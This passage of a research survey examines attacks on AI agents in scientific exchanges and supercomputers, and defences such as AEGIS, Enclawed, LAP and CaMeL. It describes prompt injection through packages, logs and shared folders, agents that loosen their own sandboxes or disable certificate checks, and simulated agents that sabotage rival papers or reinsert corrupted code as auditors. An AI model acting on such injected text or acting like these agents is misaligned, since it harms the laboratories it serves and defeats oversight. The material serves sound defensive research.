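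A few agents also developed defensive habits without being told to. One began posting regular warnings about suspicious content, although its instructions contained only a general request to protect its owner's data. Another wrote a privacy manifesto that became one of the forum's top posts. Other agents later echoed its wording when they refused attacks that had worked before.

This is encouraging, but the manifesto spread much as the false accusation did, with agents seeing a popular post and adopting its message. An attacker could promote a harmful norm the same way. Microsoft Research also gives no success rates for most of these attacks and had no comparison platform without the manifesto, so we can't tell how much protection the new habits gave. The case studies show that the attacks are possible with real agents and real histories, but not how often they would work or how newer models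 would respond.

### Fake replications and false failures

An attacker could easily turn the false auditors into false replicators. Suppose A's altered package reports that the new additive works. Three accounts then post that they repeated the experiment and got the same result, and each mentions the other two. B's agent asks one of them for details, receives a plausible answer, and now has a claim and three confirmations that all come from the attacker.

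A rule that authors can't verify their own work doesn't prevent this, because an author's other accounts would satisfy it.

Even a slight suspicion of fakery greatly affects how much replications should count. Suppose B's agent thinks the additive has a 30% chance of working. An honest replication succeeds 90% of the time if the additive works and 10% of the time if it doesn't, so each success multiplies the odds that it works by 9. If the agent has no suspicion of fakery, three independent successes multiply the odds by 729 and raise the probability from 30% to 99.7%.

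Now suppose there is a 10% chance that one attacker runs all three accounts and would report success whatever the truth. The three reports then multiply the odds by

(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9³) / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1³) ≈ 7.5,

and the probability rises only to 76%. A single honest replication that B arranged itself would raise it to 79%. More accounts from the same crowd wouldn't help much either. If the chance that they are all fake stays at s, their unanimous support can never multiply the odds by more than 1/s, which is 10 here. B's agent therefore gains more by choosing one replicator itself than by counting the ones who come forward.

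The false accusation suggests the opposite attack, in which a rival discredits a sound result. The rival needs one respected agent to post that A's experiment failed to replicate. If other agents behave as Microsoft's did, they will report more failures that never happened, and votes will push A's defence down the page. B's agent should ignore reports of success or failure that come without new measurements, however many there are.

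Measurements can be faked too, but that takes more work than writing a comment. Readers can also inspect measurements, though at present they often have little to inspect. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 automated research systems, five of them from outside computing research. Of the 24, 83% released code but only 38% released the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run. Without traces, a reader can't easily distinguish an account that reran the code from one that only claims to have done so.

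### How hard is it to get fake accounts?

On Moltbook, one person could register many agents with a simple loop. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the site had no rate limit on registration and no way to check whether an "agent" was an AI or a person with a script. Using an exposed database, Wiz counted about 17,000 owner accounts behind 1.5 million agents, but one person could presumably hold several owner accounts. The count also doesn't show how unevenly the agents were spread among owners. If a few owners ran most of them, the number of agent accounts expressing a view would be an even worse guide to how many people held it.

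An attacker might not have needed new accounts, because the database held login tokens for every agent, including those with the highest reputation. Anyone who found it could have posted as any of them. Wiz also edited existing posts without logging in. The Moltbook team closed these holes within hours of hearing about them, but until then, an agent's good reputation was no evidence of who had written the posts under its name.

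Stricter checks have failed as well. *Identity Theft in AI Conference Peer Review* (Shah, Bok and colleagues, 2025) describes 94 fake reviewer profiles that staff found on OpenReview, the platform that most leading AI conferences use. Dishonest researchers had signed up under other scientists' names, with those scientists' affiliations and publications, and then tried to get assigned to review their own papers. Some had several profiles. All 94 profiles had passed an email check, and 92 of the addresses were at reputable universities. In many cases, someone with legitimate access to a university's email system had created an extra address that resembled another person's name.

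Shah and colleagues recommend linking reviewers to earlier papers submitted from the same account, looking closely at profiles created just before a deadline, and requiring an established researcher to vouch for newcomers. Vouching works only if the established researcher also faces consequences when the newcomer cheats.

Publication history is a weaker credential for agents than for people. A human impostor has to use someone else's record because building one takes years, but the simulated laboratory in AgentRxiv wrote 40 papers for $92. An attacker could therefore give each fake account a modest record of its own. Vouching works better for agents because it ties each new account to a person or institution with something to lose.

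### How far can a ring of reviewers reach?

In a reviewer ring, members agree to give one another's papers high scores. *Looking for Bidding Teammates* (Xing and Brian, 2026) models a trust problem in human rings as a game. Researchers who have never met now advertise on public social platforms for partners at specific conferences. If one of them is assigned a partner's paper, writing the flattering review takes effort and risks a penalty, and it doesn't help the reviewer's own paper, which someone else reviews. In a single round, the selfish choice is always to review honestly. Both sides can foresee this, so the deal should never form.

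Human colluders do make deals, because they can punish partners who break them. Authors see the reviews of their papers, deadlines come every few months, and members of the recruitment group remember who kept their word. One person who runs all the accounts avoids the trust problem that limits human rings, because Sybil identities can't betray their owner except through technical failure.

*When Reviews Gate Access* (Li, Li et al., 2026) measures what collusion rings can achieve by simulating 6,660 conferences with up to 10,000 agents, each both an author and a reviewer. The model's parameters are set to match public statistics from NeurIPS and ICLR. Four reviewers score each paper, and the conference accepts the top 27%. Ring members give their allies' papers the highest score. Reviewers can also sabotage a rival by reporting a score two levels too low. The conference audits 1% of dishonest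 reviews and bans the culprits from submitting for two rounds.

Under random assignment, a ring's reach depends on one number, which Li and colleagues call the exposure index:

E = Rm/A.

R is the number of reviewers per paper, A is the size of the reviewer pool, and m is the number of the author's allies in it. Strictly, the denominator is A − 1, since authors don't review their own papers. E is the average number of allies among a paper's reviewers. The chance of getting at least one ally is between 1 − e⁻ᴱ and E. These bounds are almost equal when E is small.

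Take a ring of 20 in a pool of 10,000. Each author has 19 allies among the other 9,999 reviewers. If the platform draws three reviewers at random, the chance that at least one is an ally is

1 − (9,980/9,999) × (9,979/9,998) × (9,978/9,997) ≈ 0.57%.

In a pool of 100, each member of the same ring has 19 allies among the other 99 reviewers, and the chance is 48%. Random assignment therefore protects a specialised exchange with a hundred qualified reviewers much less than it protects a large conference.

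An ally among the reviewers changes the outcome only if the paper is near the cutoff, as about 31% of boosted papers were. In the simulated pool of 10,000, with four reviewers per paper, a ring of 20 got 0.243% of its papers accepted through collusion.

Real conferences let reviewers bid for the papers they want, and this removes the protection. If the conference grants each ally's bid independently with probability π, the chance of getting at least one ally is at least

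1 − (1 − π)ᵐ,

which doesn't depend on the size of the pool. With 19 allies and π = 0.3, it is 99.9%. On average 5.7 of the allies' bids succeed, which is more than the four places available, so allies can often take over the whole panel. The table shows the share of a ring's papers that got in because of collusion, in a pool of 10,000:

| Ring size | Random assignment | 10% of allies' bids granted | 30% of allies' bids granted |
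|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.055% | 11.2% | 29.2% |
| 20 | 0.243% | 42.7% | 71.0% |

Agents on an open exchange usually choose what to read, comment on and verify, like reviewers at a conference that grants every bid. The right-hand column may therefore be closer to their situation than the left, and even its figures may be too low.

Rings also make sabotage more worthwhile. If a reviewer pushes a rival's paper below the cutoff, another paper takes its place, but the reviewer can't choose which. In a ring of k agents, a member who treats any member's acceptance as a gain is k times as likely to benefit as a lone saboteur, at the same risk of an audit. When the conference let agents with better past scores submit more papers, reviewers used 61% of their chances to sabotage, compared with 10% under a fixed limit. Exchanges that give privileges to accounts with high reputations create a similar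 incentive.

In another 90 small conferences, Li and colleagues replaced the numerical agents with language models. Ring members running DeepSeek V4.1 Flash sabotaged outsiders at 75% of their opportunities, compared with 12% for reviewers outside the rings. For Qwen3.7-Flash, the rates were 30% and 13%. The gap shrank but remained when the instructions told ring members to count only their own papers (39% against 12% for DeepSeek, 26% against 15% for Qwen). Being told that they belonged to an alliance seems to have been enough on its own to make these agents sabotage outsiders more often.

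The prompts listed sabotage as an option, so this experiment doesn't show whether agents would think of it unprompted. Sabotage's effect on quality is also unclear. It reduced the total value of accepted papers in the numerical simulations but raised it by about 8% in the DeepSeek simulations under the fixed limit, possibly because fewer authors held their papers back.

### Random assignment, caps and costly identity

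Random assignment is the best-supported defence against rings. *Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments* (2020) introduced a version that still tries to match papers with suitable reviewers but caps the probability of any particular pairing. According to Xing and Brian, random assignment also prevents colluders from telling whether a partner broke the deal or bid for the paper and wasn't assigned it, so they can't reliably punish cheating. They estimate that it reduces the quality of the match between reviewers and papers by 5% to 15%. An exchange that publishes who chose to review what would lose this second benefit, although the same record would help outsiders look for rings.

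Collusion rings are hard to detect after the fact. In Xing and Brian's simulations, the best detector scored 0.322 on F1, a measure that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect detector. Collusion displaced 70 honest papers but changed the average quality of accepted papers by only 0.002, because the ring's papers were about as good as the ones they replaced. An operator who monitored only the average would miss the collusion. Fabricated contributions might lower the average more, but other agents would have built on them by the time the operator saw the drop.

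Caps work well if they are strict enough. To keep a ring of 20 from reaching more than 10% of its members' papers, a conference would have to grant fewer than 0.55% of allies' bids, or 2.6% for a ring of five. The platform doesn't know who is allied with whom, so it would have to apply the cap to every pair of accounts, including those of honest reviewers who bid because they know the subject.

Li and colleagues also tested a cap on the number of allies each agent could have, in groups of 100 agents who chose their own partners. The value of accepted papers fell by 0.6% with a cap of five allies, 16% with a cap of 50, and 35% with no cap. A real platform can't count secret alliances, so this result is more useful for measuring the danger than for setting a rule. Dropping the highest and lowest score for each paper is easier, and it removed 31% of a ring's advantage in pools of 50.

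All these defences rely on counting accounts, so they fail if an attacker can freely create them. Li and colleagues don't model fake identities, but their arithmetic extends easily to them. Suppose an attacker adds 5,000 accounts to a pool of 10,000 honest reviewers, making a third of the pool fake. If three reviewers are chosen at random, the chance that at least one belongs to the attacker is 1 − (2/3)³, or 70%, and the chance that the attacker controls a majority is 26%. According to the exposure index, the larger pool should make review safer, even though the attacker controls all the new accounts.

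Charging a fee for each account limits this. In the same pool, the attacker needs about 360 accounts for a 10% chance of controlling at least one of three reviewers, which would cost only $360 at $1 per account but $36,000 at $100. Honest newcomers must pay the fee too, and $100 may deter a small laboratory more than $36,000 deters a well-funded attacker. An attacker can also spread the cost by reusing the same accounts for many papers.

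Reid and colleagues propose linking each agent to a verified person or organisation instead, so that others can see when several agents have the same owner. An exchange could then count owners rather than agents, without limiting how many agents each owner runs. This seems better than a fee because it doesn't penalise laboratories for size. But Reid and colleagues acknowledge that proving personhood is hard at scale, and the OpenReview impostors show that a seemingly solid credential can fail.

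Verified identity would have stopped Microsoft's three false auditors from posing as independent, but it would not have helped against the 42 agents in the accusation thread or against two real laboratories that agree to praise each other. Assigning reviewers at random helps with the two laboratories, since neither can choose to review the other. To assess the accusation, B's agent has to look at the evidence and disregard the number of agents in the thread.

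### When the saboteur is the auditor

The defences so far concern who gets to judge a contribution, but a small experiment suggests that what judges are allowed to do matters too. In *How Do AI Agents Handle a Traitor in Their Midst?*, six agents running GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini carried out a simulation study of random networks. One coordinated the work, and the other five were an auditor, an analyst and three simulation leads, with the roles shuffled in each run. One of these five received secret instructions that presented five distortions of the data and the report as scientific standards, after it had refused direct requests to commit fraud. There were six runs with this saboteur and five without.

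The saboteur did the least damage as a simulation lead. In one run, the auditor read the saboteur's code and found the distortion before the code produced any data. The coordinator demanded a correction six times, but the saboteur refused, so the team left that part out of the study. In another run, the coordinator and the saboteur wrote competing scripts that kept overwriting each other's work. Even when the team caught the sabotage, the saboteur could make the team lose a third of the study by refusing to cooperate.

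As the analyst, the saboteur left the raw data alone but distorted everything calculated from them. The auditor objected to an undocumented transformation, then approved the result once the saboteur had documented it. The auditor had checked that the record was complete and consistent, but not whether the transformation made sense. People who check provenance records can easily make the same mistake, because a false result can come with an accurate record of how it was produced.

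The worst outcome came when the saboteur was the auditor. It used its authority to insert wrong calculations into all the main simulation scripts. Its teammates undid the changes, but it put them back at least six times, and the corrupted version remained on disk at the end.

Six runs across three roles are far too few to rank the roles with confidence, and all the agents ran one small model. But the auditor clearly succeeded because it could edit the work it was checking. Auditors need to read code and run it on their own machines, and they can report problems without permission to change anything. ClawdLab, for example, restricts what each role may do. An auditor without write access could still have approved bad data or rejected good data, but the simulation leads' original files would have survived for someone else to check.

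## How can an exchange leak data or waste computers and instruments?

An agent's permissions limit the damage it can do, and agents at supercomputing centres and automated laboratories often have very broad permissions. Suppose laboratory B's agent runs simulations on a university's supercomputer under its user's account. It can read the files of every project the user belongs to and submit jobs that occupy hundreds of machines. If an instruction hidden in laboratory A's package redirects the agent, the centre's logs show only a known user running permitted commands.

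Li (2026), in *Trusted Credentials, Untrusted Behavior*, uses the term "hijacked authorized agent" for a confused deputy with a supercomputer account. In Li's example, a user asks an agent to find out why a job failed, and a poisoned log file leads the agent to read data from another project. The user belongs to both projects, so the operating system allows the access. Logins verify who the user is, file permissions determine which files the account can open, and the scheduler (the program that queues jobs and assigns them to machines) counts the computing time the account uses. None of these controls records what the user asked the agent to do, so none can detect that the agent is doing something else.

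Such agents are already common. *Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents* (Zheng, Marthen and colleagues, 2026) studied Harvard's research cluster from 7 July to 1 August 2026. People who ran coding agents were 19.5% of the users observed but accounted for 55.8% of submitted jobs and 42.7% of GPU-hours. The agents shared their users' accounts, so the researchers had to tell agents from people by tracing each process back to the program that started it.

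About 77% of agent users fetched something from outside the cluster. Far more of them downloaded code or packages (58%) than ran web searches (16%), so a hidden instruction is most likely to arrive in a README file or a setup script. These figures measure exposure to attacks, not how often attacks happened. Even without an attacker, some agents disabled certificate checks, retried commands with administrator rights or loosened their own sandboxes to finish a task. One started a server that exposed the cluster to the public internet without a password. A monitor that looks for reckless behaviour would flag many agents that nobody has hijacked.

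### How one user's files reach another user's agent

The machines in a supercomputer usually share a file system, where project teams keep common folders. Suppose B's agent saves A's package in one of these folders. Later, a colleague's agent that has never used the exchange looks there for input data and reads the package's README. If that agent follows the hidden instruction, it acts with the colleague's permissions, which may cover projects that B's user can't open. Keeping an agent off the exchange therefore does little to protect it if it shares a folder with an agent that uses the exchange.

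Text can also pass between unrelated users, because schedulers often place their jobs on the same machine, where the jobs may share a temporary folder. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which one job leaves a text in the shared folder and another user's agent reads it. The attacker needs no access to the victim's project, only a job on the same machine at the right time. A centre can block this route by giving each job a private temporary folder. It can't do the same with project folders, because teams need to share them.

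Li distinguishes five channels through which an attack can reach or use an agent on a supercomputer:

| Channel | Where the attacker's text sits | What could follow |
|---|---|---|
| Shared files | A result file, cache or README | The text waits until some later agent reads it |
| Job logs | Error messages or output from a related job | The agent submits, enlarges or keeps resubmitting jobs |
| Tools | The description or output of a shared program | The agent picks the attacker's tool, or obeys its output |
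| Access to several projects | Anything the agent reads for one project | The agent discloses another project's data |
| Several agents | A message or file from a compromised agent | The agents leak data in steps that each look ordinary |

Logs are especially hard to close off, because an agent that repairs failed jobs has to read the error messages.

### Confidential data in a permitted message

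If an outside company hosts an agent's language model, the text the agent is working on leaves the centre at every step, in encrypted requests that the centre has to allow. AEGIS, the defence that Li and colleagues propose, concentrates on this route because network monitors can't read the requests and treat them as normal traffic. But the data goes to the model's provider, so a thief still has to get it from there. An exchange offers an easier route. The owner of B's agent has authorised it to post comments and contributions, so the agent can include unpublished measurements in one, and the attacker only has to read it.

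Agents may leak data without much persuasion. Singapore's AI safety institute and its Korean counterpart jointly tested three agents, and none handled every scenario correctly and safely (Singapore AISI, 2026). The agents often completed a task but opened information they didn't need or disclosed it to the wrong recipient. A laboratory that checks only whether agents complete their tasks would miss these failures.

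### An allocation spent on the attacker's work

Research groups receive an allocation, which is a fixed amount of computing time. A single command that requests 100 machines for two days commits 4,800 machine-hours of it. The attacker could use this time to run their own program, or waste it so that B's group can't finish its research.

Unusual activity is weak evidence of such an attack, since agents' normal work already looks unusual. At Harvard, agents issued commands at about 21 times the human rate and worked through nights and weekends. They cancelled 10.3% of their jobs, compared with 2.3% for people, because they often start a trial run, find a mistake and try again. Zheng and colleagues found that a third of agents' jobs finished within a minute.

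The most damaging attack may use no extra computing. Metere (2026), in *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents*, points out that a hijacked agent can change one line of an input file and make the result false, while the job keeps its usual size and the output its usual format. Rerunning the job with the same altered input gives the same false answer. If B's agent then publishes the result, a poisoned contribution enters the exchange under B's good name.

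### Wrong commands to an instrument

*When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) describes injections against a simulated team of robots controlled by language models. The attacks reduced the number of tasks the team completed and made robots act harmfully, including some that had not received the injection. Planning each robot's actions in a separate model call reduced this spread, but an attack through the robots' shared memory got around that defence. Like the exploding chemistry laboratory, this was a simulation, so it doesn't show how well a real laboratory's safeguards would work against such attacks.

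Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues tested such safeguards on real equipment, though without an attacker, in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026). Their agent, running Claude Opus 5, operated an instrument in Toronto that separates and identifies chemicals. It could choose which of 28 samples to measure and in what order, but it couldn't command the instrument directly. Software checked each request against limits that a researcher had approved, such as the method, the permitted samples and the number of measurements. The agent then needed little attention, and once worked for almost eight and a half hours without a message from the researcher.

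The checks blocked or deferred 12 of the agent's 465 tool calls, mostly for mundane reasons: a sample was already in the queue, another session was using the instrument, or the agent was repeating itself. The team didn't test the emergency stop, and the checks can't detect whether an experiment is chemically hazardous.

The limits were easy to change. About 20 minutes after approving a limit of 20 measurements, the researcher asked for every sample to be measured and raised the limit to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the new limit was written directly to the campaign's record without the approval step. The change was harmless here, but an attacker who could write to that record could raise the limit the same way.

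### A benchmark without results, and seven requirements

TaskBound, a benchmark Li proposes for hijacked agents on supercomputers, is still under development. Li's July 2026 position paper tests no agents, so it gives no success rates for the five channels. The planned scenarios cover job submission, rules about which project's files an agent may use, and silent changes to scientific parameters, data filters or provenance. Each scenario pairs a user's task with an explicit policy, and a fixed rule determines whether the agent broke the policy. TaskBound will also measure whether the agent finished its task, since a defence that blocked everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

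The paper derives seven requirements for a platform from its comparison of existing controls:

1. Limit the agent to what its current task needs, rather than everything its user can reach.
2. Label user instructions, files, tool outputs and other agents' messages with their source and how far to trust them.
3. Control what the agent sends to its language model.
4. Limit or label old files and other users' files in shared storage.
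5. Check the descriptions of tools as well as their code.
6. Cap the computing time that a redirected agent can spend.
7. Connect the actions of different agents, so that a leak in several steps doesn't look like unrelated events.

The first requirement is difficult to meet in research because scientists often don't know in advance which files will matter. A limit wide enough to avoid blocking useful work may also permit the attack.

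Some centres avoid the problem by restricting agents. Metere mentions a university centre that requires a person to approve every job an agent submits or operates. That would be hard to sustain on a cluster like Harvard's, where people who use agents submit more than half of all jobs.

Three designs from 2026 try to contain agents without a ban. AEGIS monitors what an agent does while it runs. Metere's system, Enclawed, controls which jobs an agent can start and then supervises those jobs. *LAP* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a protocol that controls access to instruments, including those in other laboratories. None of the three marks where the text an agent reads came from.

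| Design | Main harm it limits | What it assumes | Cost | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS | Data theft | An accurate list of what the task permits; a trustworthy operating system and scheduler | Below 0.055% of processor time for checking reports, but file reads up to 28% slower in a worst-case test | Prototype, tested live on one machine |
| Enclawed | Misuse of computing time | Agents start jobs only through its gate; for full protection, a hardware key in each machine | About 3 seconds per job | Prototype, tested on one machine |
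| LAP | Wrong commands to instruments | Honest instrument software and careful human approvers | Approvers' time, which nobody has measured | Proposal only |

### AEGIS: checking behaviour as well as identity

Zero trust is the principle that a system should keep checking its users instead of trusting everyone who has logged in. AEGIS applies this principle to how agents behave. Each job has a profile listing the files, network addresses, tools and data volumes that its task permits. The user can write this profile, start from a template, or have a language model derive it from the task description. A monitor in each machine's operating system records which files the agent opens, which programs it runs and where it connects. Every second, the monitor sends a signed report, called an attestation, to a central verifier, which compares the agent's actions with the profile.

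AEGIS can respond to a violation by slowing the job, cutting off its access to shared files, suspending it, or ending it and revoking its credentials. The verifier also compares agents with one another and raises an alert if one writes a file that another reads soon afterwards.

Li and colleagues ran four attacks three times each: through a shared file, a shared temporary folder, a compromised tool and a pair of cooperating agents. AEGIS detected all 12, typically after half a second. By then the attacks had sent between about 50 and 520 bytes, which is enough for a password. These attacks weren't designed to send much data, but at one gigabit per second, an attacker could send about 60 megabytes in half a second, and suspending the job takes additional time.

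AEGIS raised no false alarms on 42 harmless actions, but with so few tested, the true rate could be as high as 7%. It caught all four replayed attacks with its full set of rules, but none when it checked only which folders the agent used. It caught the compromised tool in these replays only by matching known attack phrases, which an attacker can reword.

The team wrote both the attacks and the rules, and didn't test an adaptive attack, in which an attacker who knows the profile tries to stay within it. If B's agent is allowed to read B's measurements and post to the exchange, it can post the measurements without breaking a rule, unless the profile also restricts what it can post. The alert for shared files would also be hard to use on an exchange, because agents there write files for others to read.

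### Enclawed: supervising jobs before and after they start

Enclawed, which Metere's company makes, first passes every command for launching a job through a gate. The gate checks the program, number of processes, running time and account against the centre's policy, and blocks any launch it can't fully interpret. No language model takes part in this decision, so the attacker can't manipulate the gate the way they manipulated the agent.

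Once the job starts, a supervisor runs alongside each of its processes. A process may run only while it has a lease, a permission that expires within seconds unless a group of coordinating computers renews it. The supervisor pauses the process if the lease expires and kills it if the machine's hardware key indicates tampering.

Metere tested the gate with 16 agents running Gemma 4, a small open model, each with a physics simulation to carry out. Four of them also received planted orders to start two other jobs, one with 64 processes and one that archived the user's home directory. Over five runs, these agents attempted 24 of the launches they had been ordered to make. The gate refused all 24 and allowed all 108 legitimate launches.

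The attacker's jobs were easy to recognise because the policy allowed only one program, running as a single process. A job that ran this program with the wrong settings would have passed. In one run, 12 of the 16 agents accidentally used the simulation's default settings instead of their assigned temperatures, and the gate allowed their jobs, as its policy required. Enclawed can therefore protect an allocation from large unauthorised jobs, but it can't ensure that the results are correct.

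Supervision added three seconds to each job but didn't measurably slow the simulation itself. The delay hardly matters for a job that runs for an hour, but it adds at least 5% to one that finishes within a minute, as many agents' jobs do. An attacker who can't steal computing time might also be able to stop jobs by disabling the coordinators. When Metere shut down two of the four, all 16 processes of a running job paused about three seconds later and resumed only after the coordinators restarted.

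Metere has published the test scenarios as the HPC Agent Security Benchmark. Other developers can run the same attacks, but the paper reports results only for Enclawed.

### LAP: borrowing an instrument from another laboratory

Suppose B's agent needs a spectrometer that belongs to laboratory D. Under LAP, the agent can find the instrument in a registry, but only D can grant access. D issues a temporary credential limited to particular operations, sample sizes and hours. The agent reserves the instrument under a lease, which can include a spending limit. If the agent stops renewing the lease, the instrument becomes available again.

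The protocol sorts operations by risk. Routine, reversible ones need no further approval. An operation that uses up an irreplaceable sample needs an operator's approval or a standing permission. Hazardous operations, such as those with lasers or high pressure, always need approval from a safety authority. Each approval works only once and contains a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the instrument, the operation and its exact settings. If a person approves heating a sample to 100 °C, the agent can't use that approval to heat it to 300 °C, or to heat it twice.

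These limits should stop many of the wrong commands that a hijacked agent could send to D. They wouldn't stop the agent from running a permitted but useless measurement or disclosing results it is entitled to read. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme fails if approvers sign without reading, which becomes more likely as requests pile up. A laboratory could also label a hazardous operation as routine, by mistake or to save itself trouble.

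LAP lets anyone with a valid credential for an instrument trigger its emergency stop, even if the credential doesn't mention emergency stops. This protects people and equipment, but a hijacked agent could use it to ruin another laboratory's experiment.

LAP has no implementation yet. Its developers plan to start with a simulated instrument on a laptop, which could show whether the approvals work as designed but not whether people read them carefully. The Toronto system provides some evidence that similar limits can work on a real instrument, but it covered only one laboratory and faced no attack.

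## How can agents use untrusted results without obeying them?

Some designs, unlike AEGIS, Enclawed and LAP, track the source of the text an agent reads and set the agent's permissions accordingly, whether or not the text looks harmful. For example, once laboratory B's agent has read a stranger's paper, it can no longer book instruments, even if the paper is honest and has passed every filter.

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) say that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger a harmful action. They apply this rule to the agent's output too, since a summary can steer the agent that reads it.

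Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, explain why it is better to restrict an agent based on the source of what it reads than on the content. Attackers can look for wording that gets past each new filter for malicious text, so filtering never guarantees protection, but rewording a text doesn't change who wrote it. The drawback is that this rule restricts an agent just as much after it reads an honest paper as after it reads a malicious one.

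### Laboratory A's package in a contained pipeline

The programmer Simon Willison proposed the basic design in 2023 as the "dual LLM" pattern. One model reads strangers' text but has no tools, and another has tools but never reads strangers' text. Suppose B builds a pipeline on this pattern and sends A's package through it:

1. A reader, which is a language model without tools or access to B's files, reads the package and fills in a short form.
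2. A planner, which is a separate model, receives B's request and the completed form but never the package itself. It decides what to do next.
3. A's analysis code runs in a sandbox, a closed-off environment with no network connection, no passwords and a fixed limit on computing time.
4. Ordinary software copies named fields from the form to B's memory, to other agents and to the exchange. Nothing else leaves.

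The form is a typed record, which means that each field accepts only one kind of content:

| Field | What it accepts | Entry for A's altered package |
|---|---|---|
| Metric | One of 20 listed measures | Capacity kept after 500 cycles |
| Value | A number from 0.0 to 100.0 | 91.0 |
| Dataset | One of 10,000 identifiers in the exchange's catalogue | A's dataset |
| Code hash | A fingerprint that ordinary software calculates from the code | The version of the code to run |

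*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) describes a design that lets only whole numbers, decimals, yes-or-no answers and choices from a fixed list pass from the reader to the planner. The paper reports that this reduced attack success to zero in tests on agents for shopping, scheduling and fixing bugs.

A form this small can't hold a sentence. The first three fields allow about 200 million combinations, which is 28 bits, or less than four characters of text. The planner can pass the hash to the sandbox by reference without seeing it. But a thousand forms from one package could together hold more than 3,000 characters, so Jacob and colleagues also cap the length of lists.

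| Step | What it stops | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| Reader | Orders to delete files, send data or book instruments, since the reader can do none of these | An instruction or a false table that makes the reader enter a wrong value |
| Planner | Hidden instructions, including any that would have survived a summary | A false value that leads to a bad decision |
| Sandbox | Theft of passwords and data, and unlimited use of computers | Code that prints a false result, or that exploits a flaw in the sandbox |
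| Release of named fields | An instruction that copies itself to laboratory C | The false value, now under B's name |

The real value was 81, but 91.0 is a valid number for a valid metric, so it passes every step. Rerunning A's code on A's altered table also gives 91. Jacob and colleagues explicitly leave false inputs out of scope. The pipeline still helps because an attacker who could have given B's agent any order can now only choose what goes into the form. The attacker could already do that by editing the table.

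The harm then depends on what B's planner is allowed to do with a good result. If it books a month of instrument time for any value above 90, the false value wastes that month. Booking one day first to repeat A's measurement would limit the loss to that day.

Typed records can also lose warnings. If the reader doubts a number but the form has no field for doubts, the reader passes the number on without the caveat. B should therefore add fields with fixed choices for the reader's doubts and for whether anyone has repeated the measurement.

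### Running a stranger's code

*Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) lists Docker, Podman, Firecracker and Bubblewrap as common sandboxes. These use features of the operating system, or a layer beneath it, to cut a program off from the files and network around it. Operators rely on audits rather than proofs to show that the sandboxes work. The paper cites Copy Fail, a Linux kernel flaw that let programs gain extra privileges and went unnoticed for nearly a decade. Keeping passwords off the machine is therefore safer than trusting the sandbox to hide them.

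Removing an agent's tools one at a time is a poor substitute for a sandbox. *Reachability, Not Observation* (Takashita, 2026) found that a coding agent could produce 5 of 10 effects through a shell, the program that accepts typed commands, even without a named tool for them. B needs to cut network access for the whole machine, since blocking a list of download tools would leave other routes open.

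More than half of the agent users on Harvard's cluster downloaded code or packages. A machine without a network can't download packages, so B would need a local store of approved ones. Even then, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that a hijacked coding agent could add a malicious package to a program's list of imports and wait for a person to install it. Anything the sandboxed code prints is as untrusted as A's paper, so it has to go through the same kind of form.

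### How CaMeL separates control from data

In the pipeline, the planner chooses its next step after seeing the form. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, is stricter. The planner writes the whole plan as a short program before anyone opens the package. For B's request, the program might look like this:

```
package = exchange.fetch("A's additive study")
result = reader(package, fields=[metric, value])
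if result.value > 85:
    instrument.book(days=1)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program. It calls the tools, gives the package to the reader and stores the reader's answers as variables. The planner never sees what the variables contain. An instruction hidden in A's paper can change `result.value`, but it can't add a line to the program. Security engineers call this separating control flow (which actions happen, and in what order) from data.

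An attacker can still affect which branch of the program runs. For example, a value of 91 triggers the booking and 80 doesn't. But the planner wrote both outcomes in advance, so the attacker can't cause any other.

Even when the plan fixes the actions, an attacker may be able to change their details. Suppose the plan sends B's unpublished data to a collaborator whose address the reader finds in a document. An injection could make the reader return the attacker's address instead. CaMeL guards against this with capabilities, which are tags that travel with every value. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes "sources" tags, which record where a value came from, and "readers" tags, which record who may see it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy written as ordinary code.

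B could tag its measurements as readable only within the laboratory. The interpreter would then block any comment on the exchange that contained them, whereas AEGIS might allow such a comment.

Nikolaou and colleagues also check the plan before it runs. Their system translates the plan into a map of every order in which its steps could happen, and tests the map against rules such as "no isolation of a computer without approval". If the plan breaks a rule, the system returns an example of how, so the planner can repair the plan before starting a long task instead of discovering the problem halfway through. The map simplifies loops, so the system sometimes rejects a safe plan.

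### What CaMeL costs

Other teams have rerun CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, messaging and travel tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but that CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. The paper's own defence, which lets the agent keep choosing its next step as it reads, completed 59, and few attacks on it succeeded.

Garby and colleagues used the banking tasks to separate the effect of the fixed plan from that of the policies. In 97 of 144 combinations of task and attack, a normal plan would never include the action the attacker wanted, so the fixed plan was generally enough. The policies mattered for the other 47. With the policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack in the runs that finished, but it completed only 18 of 48 ordinary runs, about half as many as without them. Many banking tasks require the agent to act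 on something it found in an untrusted file, which the policies forbid.

CaMeL also uses more computing than an undefended agent. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that, with GPT-4o, CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens on the median task.

These teams were testing their own alternatives to CaMeL and may not have tuned it as carefully as its developers would. But the losses are large enough that better tuning probably wouldn't remove them all. The results agree more closely on security. CaMeL with its policies stopped every attack in these fixed sets, though an adaptive attack might succeed.

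The tags also have gaps. Suppose a plan sets a public flag to "high", then changes it to "low" if B's secret measurement is below 90. CaMeL adds a secrecy tag only when the change happens. Otherwise, the program skips that line and the flag stays public, so anyone who sees it learns something about the measurement. Garby and colleagues built a small programming language that closes such gaps, and gave a computer-checked proof that untrusted data can't affect protected actions unless the plan explicitly allows it.

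### When one agent's data becomes another agent's instruction

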